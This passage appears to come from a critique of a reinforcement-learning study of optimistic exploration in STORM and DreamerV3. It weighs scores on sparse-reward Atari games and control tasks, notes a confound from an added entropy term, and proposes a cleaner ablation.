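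The average is also a poor measure of sparse-reward exploration. In the sparse-reward game *Private Eye*, the mean score nearly doubles, but this adds only 0.04 points to the average because both agents remain below 3% of the human score. The reported averages imply that at least three of the ten optimistic runs scored above 3,600, compared with probably no more than two of the original agent's runs. This hints at better discovery, but the typical run still scored 100. In *Freeway*, neither agent scored in any run.

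Mete and colleagues also tested an optimistic version of STORM with five seeds. It averaged 6.4 in *Freeway*, where their rerun of the original scored 0. That 0 is consistent with the published code, *Implementation of STORM*, which leaves demonstrations off by default. Judging from the reported averages, one optimistic run scored about 32 and the other four scored 0. If both agents were equally likely to succeed, a single success in the ten runs would come from the optimistic agent half the time.

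In *Private Eye*, optimistic STORM averaged 2,120 and the rerun of the original agent averaged 116, but Zhang and colleagues had reported 7,781 for the original. Across all the games, they reported 122.3% without the *Freeway* demonstration, compared with 75.9% in the rerun and 80.7% with optimism. Rerunning the baseline was the right choice, but the gap between the two evaluations of the original agent is much larger than the gain from optimism.

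The sparse control tasks provide better evidence. Each allows a maximum return of 1,000, and the figures again cover ten seeds.

| Task and input | DreamerV3, mean (median) | Optimistic version, mean (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot swing-up, body state | 8.4 (1.5) | 34.6 (28.0) |
| Acrobot swing-up, images | 14.2 (0) | 38.6 (36.0) |
| Cart-pole swing-up, body state | 664.2 (762.0) | 747.1 (784.0) |
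| Cart-pole swing-up, images | 751.7 (757.0) | 795.5 (791.0) |

The mean and the median improve in all four cases. On the acrobot, a two-link pendulum, the typical run goes from almost no reward to some, as it should with better exploration, but still earns less than 4% of the maximum. On the cart-pole with body-state input, most runs of the original version already succeeded, but its two worst averaged less than 300. The optimistic version's two worst averaged at least 395, so part of the gain comes from fewer bad runs.

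These results support a modest benefit on some sparse tasks, but they don't isolate its cause. The optimistic version also adds an entropy term to the model's loss, so it differs from the original in two ways. Removing only the entropy term made the cart-pole results worse, so that term contributes to the gain. A cleaner test would keep the entropy term, set the optimism weight to zero, and count how many runs of each version ever reach the reward.
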